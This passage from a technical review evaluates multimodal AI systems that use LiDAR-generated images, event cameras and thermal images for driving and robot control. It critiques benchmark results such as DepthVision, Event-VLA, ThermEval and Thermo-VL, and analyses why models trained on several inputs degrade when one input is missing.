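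| Model | Picture | Safety-critical | Counting | Classifying objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | Camera | 53.3 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 72.1 |
| Qwen2-VL | Blended as a whole | 66.7 | 84.5 | 73.1 | 74.8 |
| Qwen2-VL | Blended by pixel | 44.4 | 85.5 | 80.7 | 70.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | Camera | 57.8 | 78.3 | 57.7 | 64.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | Blended as a whole | 73.3 | 83.9 | 53.8 | 70.3 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | Blended by pixel | 60.0 | 79.4 | 61.6 | 67.0 |

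Whole-picture blending helped most with the safety-critical questions, which makes sense because LiDAR measures distance. It made both models slightly worse at classifying objects, where colour and texture matter more. By day it changes nothing, since the system then uses the camera picture alone. Blending by pixel, however, lowered Qwen2-VL's daytime average from 78.8% to 62.7%. It presumably replaced shadows and dark cars in pictures that had nothing wrong with them, and neither model had trained on such composites.

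The gains are less certain than they look because the night test probably included only 45 safety-critical questions. All six night scores on these questions are multiples of 1/45, so the improvements would amount to six more correct answers for Qwen2-VL and seven for LLaVA. Qwen2-VL's result is also odd. With the camera alone, it scored 54.8% by day and 53.3% by night, yet the generated pictures raised its night score well above its daytime score, so they can't simply have restored what the dark had hidden. LLaVA's scores follow the expected pattern, with 83.0% by day, 57.8% by night and 73.3% at night with the generated pictures. It would also have been useful to test night photographs brightened by software, which requires no LiDAR.

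A second test covered cruise control at night in the driving simulator CARLA, with a real car on a test bench carrying out the commands. The car had to follow another one at a distance of 10 metres. With the generated pictures it braked smoothly and settled close to that distance, even when it approached at 10 metres per second, whereas with the night camera it left its lane before it reached the other car. The test used a small object detector, YOLOP, rather than a language model to process the pictures. LiDAR measures the distance to the car ahead directly, so a controller that used the scan itself might have done just as well.

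### What the scan never measured

A distance map has one number per pixel and a colour image has three, so the generator has to fill in the rest, as Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge. A red car and a white car of the same model produce the same distance map. The generator will add a plausible colour, and that colour will appear in the VLM's answers as if a camera had recorded it.

The generator can invent paintwork with little harm, but inventing a traffic light could be dangerous. LiDAR doesn't show which lamp is lit, but the night photograph may well, because a lit lamp is one of the few bright things in a dark picture. Whole-picture blending discards this information, along with brake lights and indicators, whenever the average brightness is below 0.15. Blending by pixel would keep the lamps, but it lowered Qwen2-VL's score on the safety-critical questions. Lane markings are also a problem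 because they are flat and don't show on a distance map, so the generator has to put them where roads usually have them.

LiDAR shows the shapes of objects less clearly as distance increases. The sensor used in nuScenes has 32 beams spread over 40 degrees, so at 50 metres neighbouring beams are about 1.1 metres apart vertically, and only one or two of them hit a standing adult. DepthVision merges up to three successive scans, which fills some of the gaps, but the generator still has to draw a pedestrian, a post or an empty pavement from a few points. The discriminator rewards images that look real, and an image that leaves out a pedestrian can still look real. The VLM isn't told which parts of the image are based on measurements. The 400 questions would count such a mistake as one wrong answer, so the accuracy figures don't show how often the generator adds or removes an object. Robots that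 replace a lost camera view with a predicted one run the same risk.

*Cyclops* (2026) makes colour pictures from the sparse scans of a cheap LiDAR and needs no camera after training. The colours are guesses, but lane detection and ViNT, a pretrained navigation model, worked better with these pictures than with a real camera when the lighting varied.

### Adding events after the main network

An event camera avoids much of this guesswork because it measures the dark scene directly. *Event-VLA* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) connects one to a pretrained seven-billion-parameter VLA that controls a robot arm.

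They first convert the last 40 milliseconds of events into a map with three channels. The first channel shows what is moving right now. Each event adds exp(−age / 3 ms) to its pixel, so a new event counts 1, one from 3 milliseconds ago 0.37, and one from 10 milliseconds ago 0.04. The second uses 10 milliseconds instead of 3 and divides by the activity in the surrounding pixels, so that a small moving object stands out from a busy background. The third counts all the events in the window, which preserves outlines for longer. All three ignore whether a pixel became brighter or darker, because opposite changes along a moving edge would cancel out.

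An event encoder turns the map into features. Liu and colleagues trained it to imitate the features that DINO, a widely used image encoder, produces from an ordinary photograph of the same scene.

These features never enter the main network, which processes the pictures, the arm's position and the instruction as usual. Only afterwards does an attention step let its output gather information from the event features:

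result = normalised (network output + gate × information from events)

The gate is a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the model recomputes each time. A small final network converts the result into the next eight movements. Because the events have their own attention step, they can't dilute attention inside the main network, unlike LiDAR features with a weight of zero in mPnP-LLM. If the event camera is absent, the second term drops out and the ordinary output passes through unchanged.

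Liu and colleagues checked this in normal light on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The trained model succeeded in 96.5% of trials with events and in 96.2% after they switched off the event pathway. So the camera pathway works well on its own, but it differs from the original because the team adjusted the main network with LoRA over about 140,000 training steps on eight H100 graphics processors. OpenVLA, the model whose weights they started from, scores 76.5% on the same tasks.

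The later connection also saves time. Feeding the event features into the main network along with everything else added 63 milliseconds to the 162 that each prediction already took, while the separate attention step added 2. Success rates were similar, at 95.1% and 95.6%, a difference that chance could explain over 2,000 trials.

### Events calculated from video

To test performance in the dark, Liu and colleagues made LIBERO-Cross, which repeats the LIBERO tasks with artificially darkened, noisy and slightly blurred pictures. The table gives the success rates of Event-VLA and three camera-only models. The light levels and noise are for a medium-grey surface.

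| Level | Light remaining | Signal compared with noise | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | MM-ACT | Event-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | All | – | 94.2% | 95.4% | 96.3% | 96.5% |
| LL-Mild | 1/5 | 6 times as strong | 91.7% | 93.9% | 95.9% | 96.1% |
| LL-Dark | 1/9 | About equal | 89.3% | 91.6% | 93.0% | 96.5% |
| LL-Severe | 1/27 | A quarter as strong | 61.9% | 61.2% | 69.6% | 95.6% |

The camera models perform surprisingly well until noise obscures the image. At the darkest level, Event-VLA without its event data falls to 60.6%, similar to the others, so the event data accounts for nearly all of its advantage.

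But the experiment didn't use an event camera. LIBERO has no event data, so Liu and colleagues trained a network to predict event maps from the simulator's video, without access to the robot's actions or to future frames. They seem to have given it the clean frames, since they describe the events as coming from an additional sensor that observes the same motion. If so, the event maps were just as good at the darkest level as in full light, and the nearly constant success rate is to be expected. The benchmark would then show that the model can switch to a second, undamaged source of information, but not that a real event camera would supply one.

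Liu and colleagues also ran tests on a real Franka arm with a real event camera, using four tasks such as putting a tennis ball into a box. Each model had 40 trials per light level. In near-darkness, Event-VLA succeeded in 52.5% of trials, compared with 15.0% for π0 and 12.5% for OpenVLA-OFT, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. However, Event-VLA succeeded in 72.5% of trials in normal light, so darkness lowered its success rate by 20 points on the real arm, compared with less than one point in the simulation. In one failure, the target had so little contrast and moved so little relative to the camera that it triggered too few events, and the robot misjudged the target's position.

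### A real arm at measured light levels

Zhai, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *E-VLA*, used real events in all their tests. They mounted a camera that records both pictures and events on the wrist of a small robot arm, recorded 724 demonstrations at between 40 and 200 lux, and trained SmolVLA to use the events in several ways. The table shows success at picking up an object and putting it in a cup, from ten starting positions.

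| Input | 75 lux | 40 lux | 30 lux | 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures only | 100% | 80% | 35% | 0% |
| Pictures brightened by software (RetinexNet) | 100% | 100% | 80% | 10% |
| Pictures plus images reconstructed from events | 80% | 60% | 10% | 5% |
| Events drawn onto the pictures | 100% | 100% | 75% | 60% |
| Events through a trained adapter | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% |

The third row is relevant to the idea behind DepthVision. An existing network, E2VID, turned the events into normal-looking images, which the robot received as a second camera view. Averaged over six light levels, the robot scored 35.8% with this second view, compared with 47.5% using no events at all. E2VID is designed for a steady stream of events, but an arm that moves and pauses produces an irregular one, and the reconstructed images were blurred or showed duplicate objects. A better way of running E2VID raised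 the average to 53.3%, still far below the adapter's 94.2%. A synthetic image can therefore lose much of what the sensor measured, even when its format suits the model.

Drawing the events as coloured dots on the photograph adds no weights and works much better, but the policy has to learn how to interpret the dots in the dark. When Zhai and colleagues trained only on demonstrations at 200 lux, success at 20 lux was 10% with the dots and 45% with the adapter.

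The pictures-only result would be better with many ordinary cameras. This camera has a low fixed gain, so its pictures are rather dark even at 200 lux and almost black at 20 lux, roughly the light under street lamps. A longer exposure would brighten them but blur moving objects. With an exposure of 300 milliseconds, success with pictures alone fell to 40%, while the adapter reached 85%.

Event cameras also have limits. With the adapter, the arm still succeeded in 80% of trials at 4 lux, but in only 35% at 2 lux, where sensor noise began to drown out the signal. When sorting objects by colour in the dark, it picked them up reliably but put them in the wrong cup more often.

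### Questions about real drives

A moving vehicle produces plenty of events. In *EventDrive*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 471,543 samples from three sets of real recordings. Each sample has a camera frame, events and text. The benchmark has 17 tasks in four groups: describing the scene (weather, traffic, visibility and so on), answering questions about a particular object and locating it, predicting what another road user will do in the next second, and planning the vehicle's own speed, direction and path.

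The model adds an event encoder and a Q-Former to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The encoder divides each stretch of events into 20, 50 and 100 time steps, and a gate selects the division that best suits the motion. The first training stage trains only the event components, and the second also trains the language model's layers. The image encoder stays frozen in both stages.

The fairest comparison is with the same Qwen model, fine-tuned the same way but with frames only. The "hard" columns cover recordings with little light or strong motion blur.

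| Task | Frames | Frames and events | Frames, hard | Frames and events, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene questions, average of three datasets | 80.7% | 83.7% | 76.8% | 81.8% |
| Object questions | 58.4% | 65.5% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| Speed change of other road users | 36.8% | 42.4% | 20.8% | 29.5% |
| Own speed | 53.9% | 57.0% | 46.0% | 52.5% |
| Average error of planned path | 4.54 m | 3.66 m | 6.02 m | 5.41 m |

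Adding event data helps in every row of the table, and it helps more in the hard recordings except for the planned path. The gains are modest compared with those on the robot arms, and no larger than the differences between camera-only models. InternVL2.5, using only frames and with no training on these data, averaged 80.8% on the hard scene questions and beat the model with events on two of the three datasets.

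The answer key may be part of the problem, because another VLM, Qwen3-VL, wrote the scene labels from the camera frames alone. The key therefore can't contain anything that only the event camera detected. On the hard recording from DSEC, a nearly pitch-black drive through Zurich, InternVL2.5 got 4.6% of the weather questions right. Guessing among four answers would give 25%, so InternVL2.5 and Qwen3-VL must disagree systematically about weather that neither could see. All the hard object questions also come from that drive, which supplies only 65 frames.

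The labels for prediction and planning are more trustworthy, because Lu and colleagues derived them from LiDAR tracks and the vehicle's recorded path. But the comparison on these tasks is a little unfair, because events capture motion and a single frame does not. A few successive frames from the ordinary camera might give much of the same benefit, at least by day. Even with events, accuracy on the speed changes of other road users in the hard recordings is 29.5%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers.

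### When the extra sensor fails too

| System | Parts trained | Result without the extra sensor | Most realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DepthVision | Image generator only | Unchanged by day; not tested at night | Questions about real night photographs |
| Event-VLA | Event parts, plus LoRA in the main network | 96.2% in normal light, 60.6% at the darkest level | Real arm, 40 trials per light level |
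| E-VLA with adapter | Event adapter, projector and action network | Not tested | Real arm at measured light levels |
| EventDrive's model | Event parts and language model layers | Not tested | Recorded real drives |

DepthVision is by far the easiest to add to an existing model, since its generator was trained on two consumer graphics cards and works with any VLM that accepts images. A new LiDAR or mounting position would probably require retraining the generator, but this only takes scans and daytime photographs recorded together, without labels.

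It is also the system most exposed to LiDAR failure at night. If the LiDAR stops working, the generator still receives an empty or partly empty distance map and generates an image from it. By then the whole-picture blend has already discarded the camera image. Checking the number of laser points would catch a dead sensor but might miss one that has lost a narrow sector. In glare, the system relies too much on the camera instead. Kirchner and colleagues list glare among the conditions their system can handle, but a photograph washed out by low sun has a high average brightness, so the formula gives the camera full weight.

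Event-VLA degrades more gently. Without events it does about as well as a camera-only robot, which still means failing four times in ten at the darkest level. Liu and colleagues got this result by switching the pathway off, but a faulty event camera would be harder to detect. It might send noise, which the gate would have to learn to ignore, or nothing. A working event camera also sends almost nothing when the robot and its surroundings are still, so a lack of events doesn't reveal whether the sensor has failed.

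## Thermal images given to models trained on colour photographs

Thermal images look rather like black-and-white photographs, so developers often send them through a model's existing camera encoder without any additional training, whereas event data look so different that they need their own encoder or adapter. The model then answers questions about thermal images as readily as about any other picture. Its answers tend to be good for questions about shape and worse for questions about fine detail or temperature.

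### From temperatures to a three-channel picture

A thermal camera records one number per pixel, while an image encoder takes three, for red, green and blue. Software first maps a chosen temperature range to levels from 0 (black) to 255 (white). It then either copies each level into all three channels, which gives a grey image, or assigns it a colour from a palette, such as one running from blue for cold to red for hot. According to *ThermEval* (Shrivastava, Goel and colleagues, 2026), public datasets rarely include the original measurements, so most models receive only the converted images.

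An encoder begins by multiplying the three values of each pixel by trained weights and adding up the results. For a pixel with the values R, G and B, this gives

w₁R + w₂G + w₃B

If all three channels contain the same thermal value t, a detector's weighted sum of the channels becomes (w₁ + w₂ + w₃) × t. A brightness detector has three positive weights, so it still works. A detector for red against green has weights such as +1, −1 and 0, which add up to zero, so its output is practically zero everywhere. Outlines survive because they are differences in t between neighbouring pixels. Colour is lost, and so is much of the surface texture, because a patterned surface such as a striped shirt has nearly the same temperature all over.

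Applying a colour palette to a thermal image makes the model's colour detectors respond again, but the colours now represent temperature. For example, a palette that shows warm objects in orange gives a warm steel pipe the colour of a rusty one.

Brightness also means something different in thermal images. Bright areas in a photograph reflect or emit a lot of light, while those in a thermal image are usually warm, though some cameras show warm areas as dark. Many cameras also choose a new temperature range for each picture. If the range is 20–40 °C, a face at 34 °C has a brightness level of 0.7 × 255, or about 178, which is light grey. If an engine at 90 °C then comes into view and the camera extends the range to 20–90 °C, the face's level drops to 51, which is dark grey. Temperatures can't be worked out from such a picture without the scale.

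*T-CLIP* (2026) describes how thermal images affect CLIP, an image encoder that many VLMs use. CLIP can recognise objects in thermal images by their contours but is often insensitive to the heat pattern. Models built on CLIP may also describe colours and textures that the image does not contain.

### Twenty-nine scenes and 1,624 questions

*RGB-Th-Bench* (Moshtaghi, Khajavi and Pajarinen, 2025) tests 19 VLMs on 29 pairs of colour and thermal pictures, mostly from homes and industrial sites, where engineers look for leaks, poor insulation and overheating parts. Each pair has 56 yes/no questions, four for each of 14 skills. The model receives only the colour picture for half of the skills, such as counting objects, and both pictures for the other half, such as finding the warmest area or comparing the temperatures of two tanks.

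The question-level score is the percentage of correct answers, and random guessing would average 50%. For the skill-level score, a model passes a skill on a given scene only if it answers all four questions correctly. Random guessing would pass in (1/2)⁴, or 6.25%, of cases.

| Model | Colour, by question | Colour, by skill | Colour and thermal, by question | Colour and thermal, by skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
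| GPT-4o | 84.1% | 56.2% | 60.9% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.6% | 37.4% | 67.3% | 17.2% |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 79.8% | 45.3% | 63.3% | 9.9% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 79.7% | 46.3% | 63.1% | 8.4% |

If InternVL2.5's mistakes on thermal images were scattered at random, its question-level score of 63.1% would give it a skill-level score of 0.631⁴, or 15.8%, but it scored only 8.4%. On the colour questions it did better than this calculation predicts, 46.3% against 40.3%, as expected of a model that understands some scenes well and others badly. The low thermal score suggests that the model often gives the same answer to several questions that have different correct answers. GPT-4o did this in one published example, where it accepted three different orders of colours from cold to hot, although only one could be right.

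The drop in scores from the colour to the thermal columns does not measure how much thermal images hurt performance, because the questions differ. Questions about heat may be harder, and they often require the model to find "the red tank" in the colour picture and then locate it in the thermal one. Moshtaghi and colleagues therefore argue that a model's skill with colour pictures limits its skill with pairs. This seems plausible, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best model on the thermal questions, ranked only 13th on the colour ones.

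### Recognising heat and measuring it

ThermEval separates the skills more cleanly, with 55,895 questions in seven tasks of increasing difficulty. The tasks start with telling thermal images and colour photographs apart and end with estimating temperatures. The easier tasks use street scenes from two public datasets, FLIR and LLVIP. For the harder ones, Shrivastava and colleagues took over 1,000 pictures of 35 adults with a camera that stores a temperature for every pixel, and added a temperature scale beside each picture. They tested 25 models, fine-tuned one of them, Qwen2.5-VL, with LoRA, and gave the same tasks to people.

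| Task | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen2.5-VL, fine-tuned | Gemini 3 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal or colour picture (FLIR) | 99% | 100% | – | 97% |
| The same with thermal pictures in various palettes (FLIR) | 99% | 100% | – | 98% |
| Counting people (FLIR), average error | 3.55 | 1.85 | – | 1.73 |
| Reading the top of the scale, average error | 0.0 °C | 0.0 °C | – | 0.0 °C |
| Which of two people has the warmer nose, chest or forehead | 44% | 58% | 74% | 84% |
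| Ranking one person's chest, forehead and nose | 32% | 56% | 61% | 54% |
| Temperature at a marked point, average error | 2.9 °C | 1.6 °C | 1.9 °C | 2.7 °C |
| Temperature of a body part, average error | 2.1 °C | 1.0 °C | 1.5 °C | 2.0 °C |
| Temperature of a body part from 2 feet away, average error | 1.3 °C | 0.5 °C | 1.0 °C | 1.2 °C |

Recent models recognise thermal images easily, and the palette makes little difference. The older LLaVA-1.5 recognised 98% of the FLIR images in magma (black through purple to pale yellow) but only 13% in spring (magenta to yellow). However, every picture in the palette task is thermal, so a model that always answers "thermal" gets full marks. BLIP-2 scored 93% on the FLIR images in this way, after doing no better than chance when half the pictures were colour photographs. *Mutual Colormap Dependence* (2026), which recolours medical images, more carefully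 separates the effect of the palette from ordinary variation between answers by asking each model the same question once for each of six palettes and six times about a grey image.

The counting errors are large partly because some street scenes contain many overlapping figures, and even people were off by 1.73 on average. But SAM 3, a much smaller model that finds and outlines objects, was off by 2.07 on average, a smaller error than any VLM had without fine-tuning. Much of the information must therefore be in the images, and the VLMs make poor use of it.

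Some models answer temperature questions from language habits rather than from the image. MiniCPM-V 2.6 and the 8-billion-parameter version of InternVL3 sometimes gave normal body temperature, 37 °C, for a body part regardless of the picture. A thermal camera measures skin temperature, which is usually several degrees lower. The same InternVL3 model also often answered 11 when it could not work out the number of people in a crowd.

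Skin temperatures vary little from person to person, so a model can score well on body parts by always naming a typical value. InternVL3-38B had an average error of 1.5 °C on body parts, lower than people's, but 3.6 °C at randomly placed markers, where there is no typical value. Gemini 3 Pro's errors were 1.5 °C on body parts and 1.9 °C at the markers, which suggests that it matches the picture against the scale. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was off by 3.3 °C at the markers, so this ability seems to have improved quickly.

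To test for such habits directly, Shrivastava and colleagues raised or lowered the temperature of a forehead, chest or nose in an image by 1 to 3 °C and left the rest unchanged. A model that reads the pixels should be about equally accurate each time. Without fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL's error was 2.4 °C when they added one degree and 1.9 °C when they added three, but 3.6 °C when they subtracted one and 5.2 °C when they subtracted three. A model that keeps giving the same, rather high temperatures would produce this pattern.

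After fine-tuning, the error grew to 2.3 °C when three degrees were added and to 3.0 °C when three were subtracted. Shrivastava and colleagues interpret this as a better, though still weak, response to the pixels. But if they measured the error against the altered temperature, as the task implies, the same result would be expected from a model that had mainly learned the typical temperatures in the dataset. The large gains from fine-tuning may therefore overstate how well the model now estimates temperature from the image. Some of the gains may also come from testing on people the model had seen in training, since the team split the questions to balance the tasks and apparently did not keep those people separate.

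Explaining thermal images in the prompt helps only with the easiest tasks. A short description of what such images record raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy in recognising them from 71% to 96% on FLIR, but its error in estimating the temperature at a given coordinate rose from 3.7 °C to 4.2 °C.

### A separate encoder for heat

*Thermo-VL* (Thushara, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2026) starts from Molmo-7B, an existing VLM, and adds a second encoder for thermal images. The original image encoder still handles colour images, and both it and the language model are frozen. The thermal encoder has the same structure as the original and also receives the single thermal channel copied three times. It was first trained to reconstruct infrared images with 75% of their patches hidden.

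Both encoders divide their images into the same grid, so each thermal patch has a colour counterpart. The thermal features take in information from the question and the colour features. Two small networks then compute a correction for each patch and a gate that scales it, much as in Event-VLA. The model adds the scaled correction to the colour features, so the language model receives as many visual tokens as before, in a form close to the one it was trained on. An unmodified VLM receives two separate images and has to infer which parts correspond.

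Training took 34 hours on one H100 graphics processor and used about 54,000 questions on 19,500 pairs of images. Another network generated some of the thermal images from colour photographs. The team also hid a tenth of each colour image during training, which is similar to modality dropout but milder.

On RGB-Th-Bench, the question-level score for colour and thermal pictures together rose from Molmo's 60.84% to 69.15%. The colour score stayed at 77.25% by design, because without a thermal picture there is no correction and the frozen parts work as before. A manufacturer could therefore add such a component without retesting everything the model does with colour pictures alone.

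The thermal gain is about 67 of 812 questions, which is unlikely to be due to chance even though the questions cover only 29 scenes. The lead over an unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored 67.26%, is only about 15 questions and could easily be due to chance.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the new encoder, because Thermo-VL was trained on tens of thousands of questions about thermal images and Molmo on none of them. The right comparison would have been a version of Molmo fine-tuned on the same questions, with the two pictures sent separately. On the team's own benchmark, with both pictures, Molmo scored 75.8% and the full Thermo-VL scored 89.0%. The weakest variant of Thermo-VL, in which the thermal features could not draw on the question, scored 82.3%. This suggests that about half of the improvement doesn't depend on letting the thermal features draw on the question.

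### Three columns with different questions

The same benchmark, Thermo-VL-Bench, contains a result that seems to contradict the difficulties described so far.

| Model | Colour | Thermal | Colour and thermal |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 76.15% | 77.61% | 77.18% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.02% | 86.31% | 76.25% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 89.97% | 78.67% | 85.89% |
| Molmo-7B | 88.67% | 81.20% | 75.79% |
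| Thermo-VL | 88.67% | 82.23% | 88.96% |

Qwen2.5-VL's scores on colour photographs, thermal images and both together don't show the effect of swapping or adding a sensor, because each condition has its own questions. Thushara and colleagues had GPT-5.1 propose yes/no questions for each condition, then checked by hand that the intended image or images could answer them, and discarded about a fifth. Questions for the thermal condition had to be answerable from the thermal image alone, which favours obvious things such as a warm person against a cold background. Questions for the combined condition may require the model to combine the two images. The model's higher score with thermal images than with the colour photographs it was trained on is therefore not evidence that it handles thermal images better. Nor is its ten-point drop with both images evidence that adding a sensor hurts it, although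 the drop resembles the one in the mPnP-LLM experiment when LiDAR was added to the camera.

Comparisons within a column are fair. On the thermal questions, Qwen2.5-VL, which was not adapted to thermal images, beats Thermo-VL by four points, and Thermo-VL beats Molmo by only one. The separate encoder seems to help mainly when the model has to combine two pictures. The ranking also changes a good deal between columns. Qwen2.5-VL is first on the thermal questions but second from last with both pictures, so it may well have trouble relating the two.

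In *IF-Bench*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 680 multiple-choice questions about 499 infrared images. They asked each question with the infrared image alone, with a colour version that an image generator had made from it, and with both.

| Questions about | Infrared | Generated colour | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The general scene | 93.3% | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| What people or animals are doing | 74.0% | 80.8% | 80.4% |
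| Positions of objects relative to each other | 49.5% | 54.2% | 55.6% |
| The number of objects | 42.7% | 46.1% | 49.3% |
| Warm and cold areas | 58.9% | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| Reasons for a heat pattern | 88.6% | 77.8% | 87.3% |
| All ten kinds | 71.1% | 69.2% | 73.2% |

Adding a second picture, generated from the infrared image, raised Qwen2.5-VL's average by two points. This shows that the model has no general problem with receiving two pictures, though it isn't quite the same as adding a real colour camera, because the generated picture can't contain any measurement that the infrared image lacks.

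### Which tasks suffer

Models recognise places and large movements in thermal images almost as well as in colour ones, because outlines are enough. On IF-Bench, scores for counting, relative positions and actions rose by about six points when the model received a colour version of the image with no new information, so part of the difficulty with these tasks must come from the thermal image's unfamiliar look. These gains rest on fairly few questions, an average of 68 for each of the ten kinds. The gains also shrink with model size. For the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B, adding the colour version and a short description of infrared images raised the overall average by only 0.7 points, from 83.7% to 84.4%.

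Questions about warm and cold areas, by contrast, got harder with the colour version, which no longer shows the heat. The model could still explain 78% of the heat patterns from that version, so many of these questions must be answerable from common sense. A high score on "thermal reasoning" is therefore weak evidence that a model used the thermal image.

*Right Answer, Wrong Heat* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in 11 newer VLMs, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models explained their answers to the IF-Bench questions, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the explanations. On average, 36.9% of correct answers came with an explanation that was not properly based on the infrared image, though for the strongest models the share was between about 4 and 18%. Nearly half of all such explanations cited something like colour or material.

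The figure is less alarming than it sounds. The share was highest, at 49%, for questions about the general scene, which the models answered correctly 92% of the time and where the layout of a road is a good reason for calling it a road. For questions about warm and cold areas, it was only 13%. The two judges were also among the models being tested, although they mostly agreed with people on a sample of 48 answers.

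Fine movements remain difficult for models of late 2026. *Failure Modes of Vision-Language Models for Human Activity Understanding in Thermal HRI* (Hu and Chen, 2026) tested seven VLMs, each small enough to run on a single graphics processor, on 865 thermal video clips. The models had to choose the right action from 20. Qwen3.6-27B was right in 52% of cases, compared with 5% for guessing. The models usually recognised large body movements but mistook coughing for touching the face, and staggering for walking. Some of these mistakes would surely occur with colour video too. Adding a colour palette or increasing the contrast changed accuracy by no more than two percentage points in the two models tested, so improving the picture in these ways does not solve the problem.

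Training on thermal data may help more. *Beyond Omni* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the standard way of cutting an image into patches, but adds a projector for thermal images and small trained components inside the language model that process only thermal tokens. Its 9-billion-parameter model scored 70.2% on an infrared benchmark without training on it and 89.9% after fine-tuning, compared with 56.6% and 79.0% for Infrared-LLaVA, a specialised model from 2024. The comparison does not include an unmodified general model from 2026, which might have closed part of the gap.

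This pattern is fairly favourable for driving at night. A driver needs to know that a pedestrian is there and which way they are walking, and outlines are enough to show both. The pedestrian's temperature rarely matters. However, outlines are not enough to show that someone is staggering, which matters on the road because a person who staggers may step off the kerb without warning.

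## Why training on several inputs can weaken a model that later loses one

An extra sensor usually makes a model more accurate, but if that sensor fails, the model may do worse than one trained without it. Mengmeng Ma and colleagues observed in 2022 that multimodal versions of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, lose accuracy when an input is missing. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because the missing input contained useful information. Sui and colleagues measured the avoidable part, using text and pictures rather than driving sensors.

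### One network trained twice

Researchers trained the same network twice, once on text with pictures and once on text with an empty input in place of every picture. They then tested the version trained with pictures both with and without them, and the text-only version without them.

When the pictures are gone, both versions have the same structure and receive the same text. The total loss therefore has two parts:

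total loss = (score with both inputs − score of the text-only version) + (score of the text-only version − score of the first version without pictures)

The first bracket is the value of the information in the pictures. The second is the model's learned dependence on them. Lost information can't explain the second bracket because neither version has a picture.

Sui and colleagues used three datasets, in which a model has to decide whether a meme is hateful (Hateful Memes), decide whether a statement about a photograph is true or false (SNLI-VE), or classify a chest X-ray with its written report (IU-XRay). They compared several ways of combining text and picture features. Concatenation joins the two feature lists end to end, a gate computes how much weight to give each, and cross-attention lets each draw information from the other. They also tested BLIP-2, a complete VLM from 2023, with a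 classifier in place of written answers. Scores are F1, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Dataset | Design | Both inputs | Text-only version | Trained on both, picture missing | Learned dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | Concatenation | 69.5 | 69.0 | 69.0 | 0.0 |
| Hateful Memes | Gate | 68.0 | 67.9 | 67.6 | 0.3 |
| Hateful Memes | Cross-attention | 68.8 | 68.4 | 57.6 | 10.8 |
| Hateful Memes | BLIP-2 | 68.9 | 66.6 | 66.2 | 0.4 |
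| IU-XRay | Concatenation | 86.4 | 81.9 | 80.7 | 1.2 |
| IU-XRay | Gate | 82.8 | 81.2 | 80.8 | 0.4 |
| IU-XRay | Cross-attention | 84.6 | 81.0 | 80.0 | 1.0 |
| IU-XRay | BLIP-2 | 81.7 | 79.4 | 78.0 | 1.4 |
| SNLI-VE | Concatenation | 86.2 | 81.8 | 73.0 | 8.8 |
| SNLI-VE | Gate | 86.5 | 82.3 | 71.7 | 10.6 |
| SNLI-VE | Cross-attention | 86.6 | 81.9 | 66.4 | 15.5 |
| SNLI-VE | BLIP-2 | 81.7 | 77.5 | 70.6 | 6.9 |

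The other 15 combinations use stronger encoders or CLIP, and their learned dependence ranges from 0.1 to 5.5 points. The text-only version did better in all 27 cases. On average, removing the pictures lowered the score by 4.7 points, and 3.3 of those points were learned dependence.

SNLI-VE accounts for more than two thirds of that average, and many of the other gaps are too small to mean much. The IU-XRay test has only 366 examples. The Hateful Memes scores may be hardly better than guessing, since a model that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 67 if "yes" is right half the time.

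SNLI-VE has nearly 12,000 test examples, so chance doesn't explain the 15.5-point gap there. A model can score 82 on it without seeing the photographs that the statements describe. The wording of some statements reveals whether they are true, and training on text alone strongly encourages a model to learn these clues. Training with the photographs encourages this less, so part of the gap may come from a shortcut that the model trained with photographs never learned.

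Another test, on a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures called A-OKVQA, is more convincing. The model got 50.8% right with pictures and 38.9% without them, while the text-only version got 47.2%. About 8 of the 12 points the model lost were therefore due to a learned dependence on pictures. With pictures from other questions, it got 39.9% right, about the same as with no pictures.

When Sui and colleagues removed the text instead, the cross-attention network also did worse than a version trained on pictures alone, by 2 to 4 points.

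This comparison doesn't control for how unfamiliar the empty input is. The text-only version received it with every training example, while the other version never did. Some of the gap may therefore come from an unfamiliar input disturbing the network, rather than from a learned reliance on pictures.

### A rotation inside the network

Sui and colleagues looked for the cause in the weights. A layer multiplies its input by a table of weights W, and a standard piece of algebra, the singular value decomposition, splits this into a sum of simple steps:

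W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each step measures how far the input points in a direction v, multiplies that by a strength σ, and outputs the result along a direction u. The steps with the largest σ matter most, and their v directions show which input patterns the layer mainly responds to.

Suppose a layer receives two numbers, one for the evidence in the text and one for the evidence in the picture, and outputs their weighted sum. The network answers "yes" if that sum is above 0.9. The version trained only on text has weights v = (1, 0), and the version trained on both has v = (0.8, 0.6). When text and picture both give evidence of strength 1, the version trained on both outputs 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 and answers "yes". If the picture is missing, it outputs 0.8 and answers "no", while the text-only version outputs 1 for the same text and answers "yes".

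The angle between these two directions is 37°. To compare real layers, the team takes the k strongest directions of each version, arranges them as the columns of two tables V and V′, and computes k angles:

θᵢ = arccos(i-th singular value of VᵀV′)

The average of these angles measures how far training with pictures has rotated the layer. In the cross-attention network for SNLI-VE, this average was 16° in one of the layers that mix text and picture, but only 2° in the final classifier. Across all 27 combinations, the average angle in the mixing layers correlated with the loss of accuracy (r = 0.91, after adjusting for differences between model families).

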